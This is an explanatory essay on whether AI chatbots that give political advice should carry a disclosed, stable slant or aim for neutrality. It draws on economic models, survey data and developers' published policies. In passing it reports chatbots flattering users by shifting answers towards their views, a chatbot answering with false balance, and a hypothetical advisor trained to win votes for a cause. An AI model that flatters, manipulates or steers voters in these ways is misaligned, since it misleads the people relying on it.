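# Should AI advisors have a stable, disclosed slant or aim for neutrality?

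## The question and the terms it needs

People ask AI chatbots for advice on contested matters, such as which candidate to vote for, whether to back a tax, or how to judge a war. The answers seldom fall exactly in the middle, because a developer has to choose what text to train a system on and which answers to reward, and those choices push the answers one way or another. The large American developers say they aim for neutrality, or something near it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it monitors bias to keep the chatbot's responses "politically neutral", according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Some people argue that users would do better with an advisor that has a stable, disclosed slant, because people can allow for a slant they know about. Others would let users choose among several advisors with labelled perspectives.

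Suppose a tenant can ask either of two chatbots whether to vote for a cap on rent increases in her city. The first chatbot's developer discloses that its answers lean towards markets. That chatbot advises her to vote no, mainly because a cap would discourage building. The second chatbot's developer promises neutrality, but its answers vary. On Monday it gives her a mild case against the cap. On Tuesday she asks again, mentions that her grandmother rents too, and gets a mild case in favour. Her neighbour asks the same question and gets a strong case against.

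The first chatbot might well help her more. She knows which way its advice is likely to err, so she can treat a "no" as roughly what she would have expected and look at the reasons behind it. She would have learned more if it had supported the cap. With the second chatbot, she can't correct for a known slant, because any single answer may be off in either direction. She would have to ask many times, in many wordings, to find out where its answers centre.

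But this only works if she reads the notice and acts on it. She may skip it, discount the advice too little, or discount it so heavily that she dismisses a good argument about building. "Leans towards markets" also leaves out how far the chatbot leans. And if fifty thousand voters consult the first chatbot and most of them don't correct for its lean, it pushes them all in the same direction. The second chatbot's shifting answers would mislead many individuals, but their errors would partly cancel across a city.

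### Slant, drift and the other terms

A *slant*, or lean, is a systematic tendency in an advisor's answers to favour one side of a contested question. If eighty out of a hundred answers to people who asked in ordinary ways opposed the rent cap, that would be good evidence of a slant. One such answer would not be enough.

A slant is *stable* if it stays the same across wordings, similar topics, users and model versions. The market-leaning chatbot has a stable slant if it leans equally far whether the tenant types "rent control" or "tenant protection", and still does after the developer's next update. A slant is *legible* if a user can know its direction and rough size, such as from a notice that three in four answers on housing policy will favour the market side. A slant can be stable without being legible, since a chatbot could lean the same way for years without its users knowing. Rafael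 Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it is hard to know what biases shape chatbots' answers because the companies do not disclose how they train commercial models or how those models select sources.

*Neutrality* is the aim of not favouring any side of a contested question. An advisor with this aim might give the tenant the best case for the cap and the best case against it, each in terms its supporters would accept. It can still favour one side despite aiming not to. Political theorists define neutrality more exactly, but they disagree on the definition.

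*Drift* is a change in slant, from one answer, user or model version to the next, that the user cannot predict. The grandmother who turned a "no" into a "yes" is an example. Flattery can produce drift too. NPR followed Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who described his politics to ChatGPT, spent hours going through his ballot with it, and came away calling it "a people pleaser". If answers shift towards each user's views, two users with opposite politics get opposite slants from the same product, and no single label can describe both.

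*Bias* is the part of an error that repeats, and *noise* is the part that varies unpredictably. If an advisor's rent forecasts are two percentage points too high every year, that is bias, and a landlord can correct for it by subtracting two points. If they are two points too high one year and two too low the next, that is noise, and no fixed adjustment will help.

*Calibration* means that the user gives advice the weight its actual reliability and slant warrant. The tenant is well calibrated if she changes her view a little when the market-leaning chatbot argues against the cap and a lot when it argues for it.

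### What kind of question, and where the slant shows

"Should I support the rent cap?" combines several questions. Some are matters of settled fact, such as what increase the measure would allow and which buildings it exempts. Others require uncertain forecasts, like how many flats developers will build over the next ten years with and without the cap. The answer also depends on values, because somebody has to decide how much the security of sitting tenants should count against the chances of people who have yet to find a flat, or against an owner's right to set a price. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and forecast and still vote differently.

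Slant means something different for settled facts, forecasts and clashes of values. A settled fact has a right answer, so a slant that changes it is an error. A forecast will eventually have a right answer, so in principle an observer can score an advisor's record and measure its bias. A clash of values has no right answer to score against. The political scientist Andrew Hall, in *AI’s Political Architecture*, argues that contested political issues have no ground truth, and that researchers can only compare the leanings of different answers with one another. He and his co-authors do this by asking a sample of Americans whether an answer seems slanted, and which way. (Hall is a paid advisor to Meta and to the investment firm a16z crypto, on matters he describes as unrelated to this research.) Their method measures how people perceive slant, which may be the best available yardstick for value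 questions but would be a poor one for facts, because most of the sample could be wrong.

Hall also separates neutrality from truth. He wants an AI system to set out the main perspectives and be explicit about uncertainty when the evidence is mixed or values compete, but to say so when the evidence is overwhelming. In his cautionary example, from February 2024, a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini answered that this was for each person to decide. Hall concedes that deciding which questions count as settled is "enormously difficult". A developer who mistakes a live dispute for settled fact introduces a slant without noticing, whether the advisor is supposed to be neutral or to have a slant.

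A slant is most visible in what an answer recommends. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a self-described liberal Democrat in Los Angeles asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for strategic voting options in the mayoral race. She wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. This advice may not have been slanted, because the voter had supplied the goal, and advice on how to reach a goal can be sound or unsound without favouring a side. It would count as a slant if, for example, Claude tended to steer such voters towards incumbents whatever their reasons for asking.

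A slant can also show in what an answer asserts. "Rent caps reduce building" states the effect as fact, while "many economists expect rent caps to reduce building" only reports a view, and a market-leaning advisor is more likely to use the first. A slant in what an answer emphasises or omits is harder to spot. An answer on the rent cap could spend four paragraphs on construction and one line on evictions, and leave the tenant with a lopsided picture even if every sentence were true. Emphasis probably matters more than recommendation in practice, because chatbots often practise *reticence*, which means declining to state an opinion of their own on a contested question while still informing the user. A reticent advisor can still be slanted in what it emphasises. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found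 an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the partisan differences it did find seemed to come from emphasis.

A slant does not permit an advisor to state falsehoods. A market-leaning advisor may open with building permits and give more weight to the studies it finds persuasive, but it may not misreport which buildings the measure exempts. Omissions are harder to judge. If the measure exempts all new buildings and the advisor argues, without mentioning the exemption, that a cap will deter construction, it badly misleads the tenant even though every sentence may be defensible, and disclosing its slant should not excuse the omission.

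### Four combinations, of which the usual debate compares two

The tenant's choice was between a slanted, steady advisor and a neutral, drifting one. People who argue for disclosed slant usually make the same comparison, but the comparison is unfair because slant and steadiness are separate properties. Slanted and neutral advisors can both be steady, and both can drift.

In a made-up example, five tenants each ask the same four advisors about the rent cap. Each answer gets a score from −5 (strongly for the cap) to +5 (strongly against), with 0 as even-handed.

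| Advisor | Lean of the five answers | Average lean | Typical distance from 0, at face value | Typical distance from 0, once users subtract the average lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted, steady | +2, +2, +1, +2, +3 | +2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Slanted, drifting | +4, −1, +3, +4, 0 | +2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Neutral, steady | 0, 0, −1, 0, +1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Neutral, drifting | +2, −3, +1, +2, −2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

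For users who take answers at face value, the slanted, steady advisor is exactly as misleading as the neutral, drifting one. It misleads them less only if they subtract the lean, in which case it matches the neutral, steady advisor. Real users will presumably subtract only some of the lean, a case that formal models of correction handle. With the slanted, drifting advisor, a label can do harm. The second tenant got an answer of −1, slightly in favour of the cap. If she corrects for a market lean of +2, she ends up at −3, further from the middle than if she had never seen the label.

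The answer therefore depends largely on which of the four a developer can build. If steady neutrality is achievable, the case for a disclosed slant is much weaker, at least for anyone who wants advice that is useful to people on every side. If language models drift whatever their developers intend, a disclosure describes an average that few users will encounter. The case for a disclosed slant is strongest if developers can keep an advisor's slant stable but can't remove it.

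Training that keeps answers near +2 could presumably keep them near 0 just as well. The best argument that a slant is easier to keep stable is that 0 seems harder to locate. When values clash, people disagree about where the middle lies, and it moves as politics changes. A developer who chooses a slant can write down "give heavy weight to property rights and prices" and check answers against that text. This doesn't show that answers trained on a written slant will hold steady, so that has to be measured.

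### How many people ask

In October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 US adults. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% were using chatbots for information about those elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a staff report on the news site Fingerlakes1.com, adds that the share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. It also reports that, of the people who used chatbots this way, 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. That last group, which is closest to the tenant, works out at about 3% of all adults.

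Other estimates are far higher. The Princeton post cites a 40% figure for adults from the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic nonprofit, and the Carter Center, which monitors elections. It attributes the gap between 8% and 40% to how pollsters ask the question. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to get information about politics, so roughly 44% do at least occasionally. Hall and his co-authors had earlier estimated that one in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, by the polling firm Change Research, found in May that 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots.

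These surveys measured different things. "Politics" covers much more than one election, and a plan in May is not the same as use in October. The results also depend on how often someone must use a chatbot to be counted. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, so the share is 9% without the last group and 25% with it. The choice of activity matters too. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that in February 42% of adults said they used chatbots to search for information and 13% to get news, and someone who looked up a ballot measure might fairly have answered yes to either. The surveys also recruited people differently. Pew selects its panel at random and interviews some members by telephone, while Change Research found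 respondents through online advertisements and text messages.

Pew's 8%, which includes the 3%, is probably the best estimate of how many people deliberately seek AI advice about a vote. Even 40% may be too low for the share who encounter AI-written political information of any kind, because 60% of adults in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues read the AI summaries above search results. A person who reads such a summary about a rent cap has not picked an advisor and may not think of the summary as advice. A notice that the chatbot leans towards markets would have to reach that reader as well.

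## The case for a predictable, disclosed slant

The case for a disclosed slant depends on the claim that users get more out of advice when they know how the advisor leans, which they can know only if the lean stays the same. People who favour disclosure usually argue that an advisor that presents itself as neutral probably leans too, but its users don't know which way. Some go further and hold that neutrality is impossible, but others dispute this, and the case doesn't depend on it.

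### An argument journalists had first

Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, uses "the View from Nowhere" to mean the habit of claiming trust by appearing to have no view of one's own. In *What I Think I Know About Journalism* (2011), on his blog PressThink, he reduced what he had learned in 25 years of teaching to four ideas. One was that the profession "went awry" when it began to adopt the View from Nowhere.

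David Weinberger, of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, had made a fuller argument in *Transparency is the new objectivity* (Joho the Blog, 2009). He recalls asking Walter Mears, a Pulitzer-winning reporter, whom he was supporting for president in 2004. Mears replied, in Weinberger's paraphrase, that nobody could trust his writing if he told, and Weinberger answered that his own blogging couldn't be trusted unless he disclosed his choice. He argues that a reader who can see the sources and values behind a writer's position can "undo some of the unintended effects" of the writer's biases, while a claim of objectivity doesn't help her do this and encourages her to stop checking. Weinberger thinks relying on such claims made sense in print, where following up a footnote took a trip to the library, but makes less sense online, where a writer can link to everything.

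Weinberger limits the argument. He still trusts credentials for settled knowledge, and in a 2009 column for KMWorld he keeps objectivity as the standard for much of science, because a good experiment makes the scientist's preferences irrelevant. He also expects a transparent writer to show her sources, the disagreements she had to resolve and the assumptions she started from. A notice that a chatbot "leans towards markets" gives only a rough account of its assumptions and omits the sources and disagreements.

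An early reply, Nieman Lab's *On transparency, objectivity, and the near occasion of subjectivity* (2009), supported transparency but asked why journalists couldn't aim for objectivity too. I think this is a fair question for chatbots as well, since a developer could aim for neutrality, then measure and publish whatever lean remains.

*Claude's Character* (2024) describes three approaches Anthropic rejected when deciding what Claude should do when users' values differ. The first was for Claude to adopt the views of whoever it is talking to, which Anthropic called "pandering and insincere". The second was to hold "middle" views, such as political centrism or a blend of moral theories, but Anthropic objected that this still trains a model to accept a single political and moral view of the world, only a less extreme one. The third was to profess to have no opinions. Anthropic argued that models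 pick up biases in training whether or not anyone intends it, so a model that denies having opinions implies that it is "more objective and unbiased" than it is. The company preferred to train models to be "honest about whatever views they lean towards after training", even when the user disagrees.

Advocates of disclosed slant can fairly cite this, but it supports only the disclosure half of their position. Anthropic wanted Claude to be open about leanings it happened to pick up in training. It did not propose to choose a slant, and it rejected "strongly adopting a single set of views" along with mirroring users' views and claiming to have none. It also said it tried to avoid giving Claude narrow opinions, and it did not promise that the leanings would stay the same across models.

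Anthropic's public emphasis later moved towards neutrality. In November 2025 it released a method for checking how evenly Claude responds to political issues, and The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that the company wants people to see Claude as neither conservative nor liberal. Fortune (2025) reports that the announcement came amid strong political pressure. That July, President Trump had barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that put "ideological agendas" ahead of accuracy, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. But Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, before it published *Claude's Character*, so its public emphasis may have changed more than its training did.

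A slant that a developer chooses on purpose might be steadier than one that arises by accident. Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*, argue that companies should deliberately choose the perspective of the AI assistants their staff use. A political consultancy, for instance, might want an assistant with neoconservative commitments. They expect that a perspective developers train in deliberately will show up across many kinds of question, while one that comes from quirks of the training text will show up only on some topics. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

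### How much a listener can get out of an opinion

*Communication with Unknown Perspectives* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2016) gives the best theoretical support for a predictable, disclosed slant. It is an economics paper about people who consult one another, but its reasoning applies to any advisor whose opinions mix evidence with prior belief.

Suppose the question is how much a rent cap would change the number of new flats next year, and call the true answer θ. Before looking at any evidence, the advisor expects some value μ, which Sethi and Yildiz call its *perspective*. The advisor then sees evidence x, which equals the truth plus a random error with variance 1/π. A larger π means better evidence, so π measures expertise. The advisor's opinion is a weighted average of the two:

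opinion = μ/(1 + π) + πx/(1 + π)

With π = 4, the evidence gets four-fifths of the weight and the perspective one-fifth. With π = 1, they get half each.

The listener hears only the opinion and wants the truth. She multiplies the opinion by (1 + π)/π, which leaves her with the truth, plus the error in the evidence, plus μ/π. She can subtract her best guess of μ/π, but she can't subtract her uncertainty about it. If v is the precision with which she knows the perspective (one divided by the variance of her uncertainty), the noise she still faces is:

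1/π + 1/(π²v)

The first term comes from the advisor's imperfect evidence and the second from the listener's imperfect understanding of the advisor.

An expert whom she barely understands might have π = 4 and v = 0.05, which gives a noise of 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5. A less informed advisor whom she understands well might have π = 1 and v = 10, which gives a noise of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so she learns more from the advisor with the worse evidence. If she starts with a variance of 1 and no evidence of her own, the expert reduces it to 0.60 and the familiar advisor to 0.52. Sethi and Yildiz give the example of pollsters, who may be more useful with a well-known *house effect* (a firm's persistent tendency to show one party higher or lower than other firms do) than with a larger sample and an unknown bias.

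The formula does not include the distance between the advisor's perspective and the listener's own. Suppose an advisor with π = 1 has a known perspective of 20 and gives an opinion of 12. The listener doubles 12 and subtracts 20 to get 4. An advisor with the same evidence and a known perspective of 0 would have given an opinion of 2, which she doubles to get 4. She gets the same information from the extremist as from the moderate. For advocates of disclosed slant this is the central result, because it means that a large slant does not reduce the information the listener gets if she knows the slant exactly and subtracts all of it.

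But the problem shrinks quickly as expertise grows, because π is squared in the second term. The barely understood expert would overtake the familiar advisor if v rose from 0.05 to just 0.074. With π = 100, the noise would be about 0.01 even at v = 0.05. This fits Weinberger's exception for science, since an advisor with overwhelming evidence gives its perspective little weight. Knowing the slant helps most on uncertain forecasts. The formula doesn't apply directly to clashes of values, because there is no θ to recover.

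### Familiar advisors and separate audiences

A listener learns something about an advisor's perspective from each opinion she hears, so v grows with use. By Sethi and Yildiz's formula, if the listener's expertise (π) is 1, v rises by 0.67 when she hears an advisor whose expertise is 1, but by only 0.08 when she hears one whose expertise is 4. The second gain is smaller because an expert's opinion mostly reflects the evidence and so reveals little about the expert's perspective.

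As a result, people become attached to advisors they have learned to read. They go back to them, understand them better each time, and may stop consulting others who know more. In one set of simulations, expertise was equally likely to be 1 or 2 in each round, and everyone began with v = 0.3. In groups of seven, ten and fifteen, about nine in ten people ended up relying on three to five others. In the groups of seven, fewer than 2% kept consulting all six others.

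Whole groups can also separate. If two people who start out identical consult the same advisor on the same day, the one with better evidence of her own will learn more about the advisor's perspective. That small difference can lead them to different advisors later and eventually produce groups that listen only to their own members. Sethi and Yildiz prove that this can happen when people's initial understanding of one another is neither too good nor too poor, though they don't show that it is common. The users of two chatbots could therefore drift into separate audiences without any initial political disagreement.

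These results arguably support disclosure. If everyone's initial v is above a threshold, which is 0.5 when expertise ranges from 1 to 2, attachment no longer keeps anyone from switching, and in the long run people consult whoever is best informed. A precise enough label could raise v above the threshold from the start. Users could then switch to a better-informed chatbot without first spending months learning to interpret it.

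Disclosure may help a neutral advisor as well. Richard Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, models people who receive a stream of reports from a source that may be biased by an unknown amount. If the reports average 5, the truth could be 5 with no bias, or 3 with a bias of 2, and more reports only improve the estimate of the sum. People who start with different beliefs can therefore disagree indefinitely, even if the source is unbiased. So a developer who builds a neutral advisor but can't convince users that it is neutral loses much of the benefit. A disclosed slant has the same weakness if users doubt the disclosure.

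Sethi and Yildiz assume that advisors report their opinions truthfully. The size of a known bias matters again when advisors choose their words to get the outcome they want. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, by Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), a leader can consult an aligned advisor, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the better-informed advisor's bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned advisor to keep the better-informed one truthful, and eventually drops the better-informed one. A chatbot whose developer trained it to win votes for a cause would be closer to this case, and users would need more than a label stating its perspective to decode its answers.

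### When a known slant beats an unknown one

Real users will not subtract the whole slant. Suppose the market-leaning chatbot overstates how much a rent cap would reduce building by b percentage points, and the tenant subtracts a share k of that slant. Her remaining error is (1 − k)b. She doesn't know the other chatbot's slant, which is equally likely to point either way and has a standard deviation of s. She can't correct for it, so her typical error is s.

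If both chatbots are equally good in other respects, and she judges them by their average squared error, she compares (1 − k)²b² with s². The slanted advisor wins only if:

(1 − k)|b| < s

If b = 5 and s = 3, a tenant who removes 60% of the disclosed slant is left with an error of 2, which is better than the 3 she would get from the unknown slant. If she removes only 30%, she is left with 3.5, which is worse. The two are equal when she removes 40% (k = 0.4). She can also correct too much. If she subtracts 8 points from a slant of 5, she is off by 3 in the other direction, which is no better than the unknown slant.

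A steady neutral advisor still beats both, unless k = 1, when it ties with the advisor whose slant is known. It doesn't have to be perfectly neutral. With k = 0.6, a supposedly neutral advisor with an unnoticed slant of 1 point would do better than one with a disclosed slant of 5.

The advisor's slant also has to be steady. If it varies around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the tenant who removes 60% of the average slant has an average squared error of 4 + 1 = 5. That is still better than the 9 she would get from the chatbot with the unknown slant. If the standard deviation is 2.5, her average squared error is 10.25, and she would have done better with the other chatbot.

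The second chatbot's slant might be fixed but undisclosed. Asking again then won't help her, and everyone who uses the chatbot errs in the same direction. Or the slant might vary independently from answer to answer. In that case, she could ask three times and average the answers, which would cut her typical error from 3 points to about 1.7, less than the 2 points left over from the known slant. Independent errors also largely cancel across a city's voters, while the leftover 2 points do not. A disclosed slant can therefore be better for each voter who asks once but worse for the result of the vote.

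### What drift does to learning

Users could in principle learn an advisor's slant without any label by checking its answers against what happened. How well this works depends on how much the slant changes between checks.

Suppose it takes a random step of variance q between one checked answer and the next, and each check measures the slant with noise of variance r. Let P be the variance of the user's uncertainty just before a new answer. Checking that answer reduces the uncertainty to Pr/(P + r), and the next step adds q. The uncertainty stops changing when these balance:

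P = Pr/(P + r) + q, which gives P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2

With q = 1 and r = 1, a user's uncertainty about the slant, P, settles at 1.62. It would be 2 if she remembered only the last check, so all her earlier checks help very little. With q = 0.01 and r = 1, P settles at 0.105, about a tenth of what it would be if she remembered only the last check. If the slant never moves, P keeps shrinking towards zero as she makes more checks.

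These figures can be put into the noise formula, where v is 1/P. For an advisor with π = 1, the total noise is 2.62 if the slant drifts quickly and 1.105 if it drifts slowly. The slowly drifting advisor is almost the same as the well-understood advisor in the earlier example. A user can never understand the quickly drifting advisor that well, however long they use it.

Better evidence can make up for drift, at least on factual questions. With π = 4 and the same fast drift, the noise is only about 0.41, even with r set to 4 to reflect that an expert's answers reveal less about its perspective. Users would be right to prefer that advisor to a steady one with π = 1.

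In Sethi and Yildiz's *Supplement to “Communication with Unknown Perspectives”* (2016), perspectives also change, but in a more orderly way. Everyone sees the true outcome after each round and adjusts their perspective towards the average of past outcomes. Perspectives therefore converge, and in the long run people consult the best-informed advisor. Early on, people are more attached to familiar advisors than in the basic model, because those who are unsure of the underlying average give their own evidence less weight. If they hold their initial views firmly enough, this early phase can last almost indefinitely. But a listener who has seen the same outcomes can predict much of the change, which she can't do when developers retrain a chatbot for their own reasons.

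Such an update would be more like a sudden jump than a series of small steps. Suppose a user knows the slant exactly, and an update then shifts it by a random amount with variance 4. With r = 1, she needs to check four answers to bring the variance of her estimate down to about 0.24. Few people will check even that many, partly because many answers are hard to check. The effect of a rent cap on building takes years to show, and a question of values never produces an outcome that could settle it. Most users would need somebody else to measure the slant again after each update and tell them the result.

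### Advice against the advisor's own lean

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in a 1985 *Journal of Politics* article that the slant itself can make biased advice worth having, so it isn't always something users should try to remove. He showed that a rational decision maker should, in some reasonable circumstances, seek out advice slanted towards what she already favours, even if it is no easier to get and she doesn't enjoy hearing it. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy. A biased advisor who unexpectedly recommends against their own lean warns the leader of a danger in a way that a neutral advisor can't.

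*Optimal News Bias with External Information* (Lorenzo Vidal and Richter, 2024) gives a numerical example. Ann must vote for a left or a right policy and thinks the left one has a 60% chance of being correct. A left-leaning source recommends "left" 80% of the time when left is correct, but also 50% of the time when right is correct. Hearing "left" therefore multiplies the odds on left by 1.6. Hearing "right" multiplies the odds on right by 2.5, because the source recommends "right" 50% of the time when right is correct and only 20% of the time when left is. Ann's confidence in left would rise from 60% to 71% after the expected message, while her confidence in right would rise from 40% to 62.5% after the unexpected one.

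The table shows her chance of voting correctly with each source. The right-leaning source mirrors the left-leaning one. The neutral source is an addition to the original example and has the same average accuracy as the others.

| Ann's source | Correct when left is right | Correct when right is right | Ann's chance of a correct vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% |
| Left-leaning, and she knows it | 80% | 50% | 68% |
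| Neutral | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Right-leaning, and she knows it | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| Equally likely to lean either way | 65% on average | 65% on average | 65% |

The source that shares Ann's lean helps her most, but only if she knows which way it leans. If she can't tell, its recommendations help her no more than the neutral source's, as the last row shows. A shared lean matters even more for a voter who is 70% confident in left. That voter would expect the neutral and right-leaning sources to say "right" too often even if left were correct, so only a "right" from the left-leaning source could change their vote.

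*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) explains the preference as a kind of delegation. A person who acts on a one-word recommendation in effect hands over the decision, so she wants an advisor that would decide as she would if she saw all the evidence.

This advantage of slanted advice is real, but it depends on each user having an advisor that suits her. A voter who is 60% confident in right would do worse with the left-leaning source than with the neutral one, by the same three points that Ann gains. A single slanted advisor serving equal numbers of both kinds of voter would therefore do no better overall than a neutral one. Which advisor suits a user also depends on what else she will hear. In Lorenzo Vidal and Richter's example, Ann should switch to the right-leaning source if she expects a friend to pass on separate right-leaning news before the vote.

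There is also a long-term drawback. *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Wing Suen, 2004) points out that people who prefer like-minded advisors will mostly hear their existing beliefs confirmed, which can polarise opinion and make early mistakes last. Ann, for example, would hear "left" 68% of the time. The argument is also about bare recommendations, which the Princeton audit rarely found in chatbots' answers about voting. A surprising concession within an answer could be similarly informative, such as a market-leaning chatbot saying that a particular cap would hardly affect building, but the user would have to notice it.

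### What subtraction cannot restore

The calculations for subtracting a slant all assume that it shifts an answer by some amount. Gentzkow and colleagues call this kind of bias distortion and distinguish it from filtering, where the source passes on only some of its information. If a source adds a constant to every number it reports, a reader who knows the constant can recover the original numbers exactly. But if the source leaves facts out, a reader who knows its slant can infer only what kind of fact is probably missing.

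As an example, Gentzkow and colleagues compare the opening paragraphs of news reports on a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Only Fox News's opening mentioned that American troops had captured eight Iraqis, only the *New York Times*'s reported local anger, and only Al Jazeera's described the civilian corpses in the hospital. A Fox News reader who knew exactly how far the channel leaned could have guessed that its report favored the American side, but not that the dead included a child and two elderly Iranian visitors.

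Knowing a source's bias can lead a reader to think it is hiding something when it isn't, because she can't tell whether a silent source is withholding bad news or has nothing to report. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) examines this problem for experts who may be uninformed. If the listener knows that an expert wants her to believe a value is high, she takes silence as a sign that it is low, and acts on that. When the expert in fact had nothing to report, the listener would have done better not knowing about the bias. In other cases disclosure helps her, so the overall effect depends on how often the expert is uninformed.

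The tenant faces both problems. If the market-leaning chatbot doesn't mention evictions, she may never think of them, or she may assume it left out strong evidence when researchers have found little. Weinberger's fuller kind of transparency would help, because links to sources and opposing arguments let a reader find what an answer omits. The developer could also require every answer to include the best evidence for the cap. The tenant would then miss much less, but the answers would also lose most of their slant in emphasis.

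## The case for aiming at neutrality

If a chatbot with a pro-market slant has to include the best evidence for the rent cap in every answer, it is already close to what defenders of neutrality want. They would ask why its developer should keep the rest of the slant.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) doubt that full neutrality exists, but they set out reasons for wanting it. Some of these reasons are moral. A neutral advisor leaves the decision to the user and shows equal respect to people whose values conflict. Neutrality also suits questions on which reasonable people disagree and nobody can be sure who is right. A more practical reason is that one chatbot may advise a large part of an electorate, so even a small lean could matter.

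### Maximum equal approval

Neutrality is easy to promise but hard to check, so its defenders need a testable definition. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes one in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), after rejecting some simpler ideas. Accuracy is not enough, he argues, because a chatbot can mislead people using only true statements. He also rejects the idea that a neutral chatbot should have no effect on what people believe. A developer could train for that by penalising any shift in users' voting intentions, but the resulting chatbot might hide a good argument, or even lie, to keep a user from changing her mind.

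Stray calls his own definition of neutrality *maximum equal approval*. On a controversial topic, a chatbot should give an answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. People can approve of an answer without agreeing with it. A supporter of the rent cap can approve of an answer that sets out the case against the cap, provided that it also represents her own case fairly. Stray doesn't object if the answer changes her mind through better facts and arguments.

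Suppose a developer shows five draft answers about the cap to 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents, and asks each person whether each draft fairly includes their view. The percentages are invented.

| Draft answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mostly the case against the cap | 34% | 92% | 63% | 34% |
| B. One vague sentence for each side | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
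| C. The best evidence for each side | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| D. C, plus three paragraphs on evictions | 97% | 64% | 80.5% | 64% |
| E. C, in plainer language | 84% | 73% | 78.5% | 73% |

Draft C is the best choice under maximum equal approval. Draft B treats the sides just as equally but satisfies fewer people, because its vague wording represents nobody's case well. Draft D has the highest average approval, so a developer who maximised that average would choose it, even though it satisfies opponents less.

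Draft E is harder to judge because more people on both sides approve of it than of C, so choosing C means giving up some approval to make the sides more equal. Stray also describes his rule as choosing the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. One natural reading of this favours E, since even the less satisfied side reaches 73%. But if the chatbot's answers always had an eleven-point gap in favour of the same side, that would be a slant. A developer could perhaps accept gaps in single answers and require them to even out across many topics.

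Approval is an imperfect guide to fairness because a supporter who doesn't know the best argument for the cap can't notice that it is missing. The rule also gives each side equal weight no matter how few people are on it, so someone must first decide which views count as sides.

### How Wikipedia does it

Stray describes his rule as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, which he considers successful. Under that policy, editors should fairly represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published. They should attribute opinions to the people who hold them, and should not present contested claims as facts or facts as opinions.

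Wikipedia and Stray differ on how much space a view deserves. Wikipedia's editors weight views by their prominence in reliable sources, so its article on the Earth doesn't treat flatness as one side of a debate. Stray would ask the people on each side what they consider fair. If most published studies found that rent caps reduce building, a Wikipedia article would report this even if most supporters of caps thought it unfair. A developer who followed Stray's rule might have to soften the finding. But Wikipedia's approach depends on the editors' view of which sources are reliable, and readers who distrust those sources won't accept the result as neutral.

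Wikipedia's rule seems better for forecasting how many flats developers will build, since evidence can inform the forecast. Stray's seems better for weighing tenants' security against owners' rights, because no source is an authority on that.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI released the current version on 29 October 2026, and its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five underlying values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

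OpenAI addressed neutrality more directly when it introduced the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, saying that its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and default to objectivity. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, OpenAI said it would never intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT through system messages, the instructions a model receives before the user types anything. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found the October 2026 text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, so the default to objectivity has presumably survived.

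Neutrality is only a default for OpenAI. The company lets developers and users override most of its guidelines, so a debating club could ask ChatGPT to argue only against rent caps. In its test for political bias, OpenAI also counts a refusal to engage with a political question as bias unless the Model Spec gives a valid reason for it.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic wants people of every political persuasion to have good reason to see Claude as "fair and trustworthy" (quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*). It wants Claude to give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. It also says Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions, just as most professionals who deal with the public don't.

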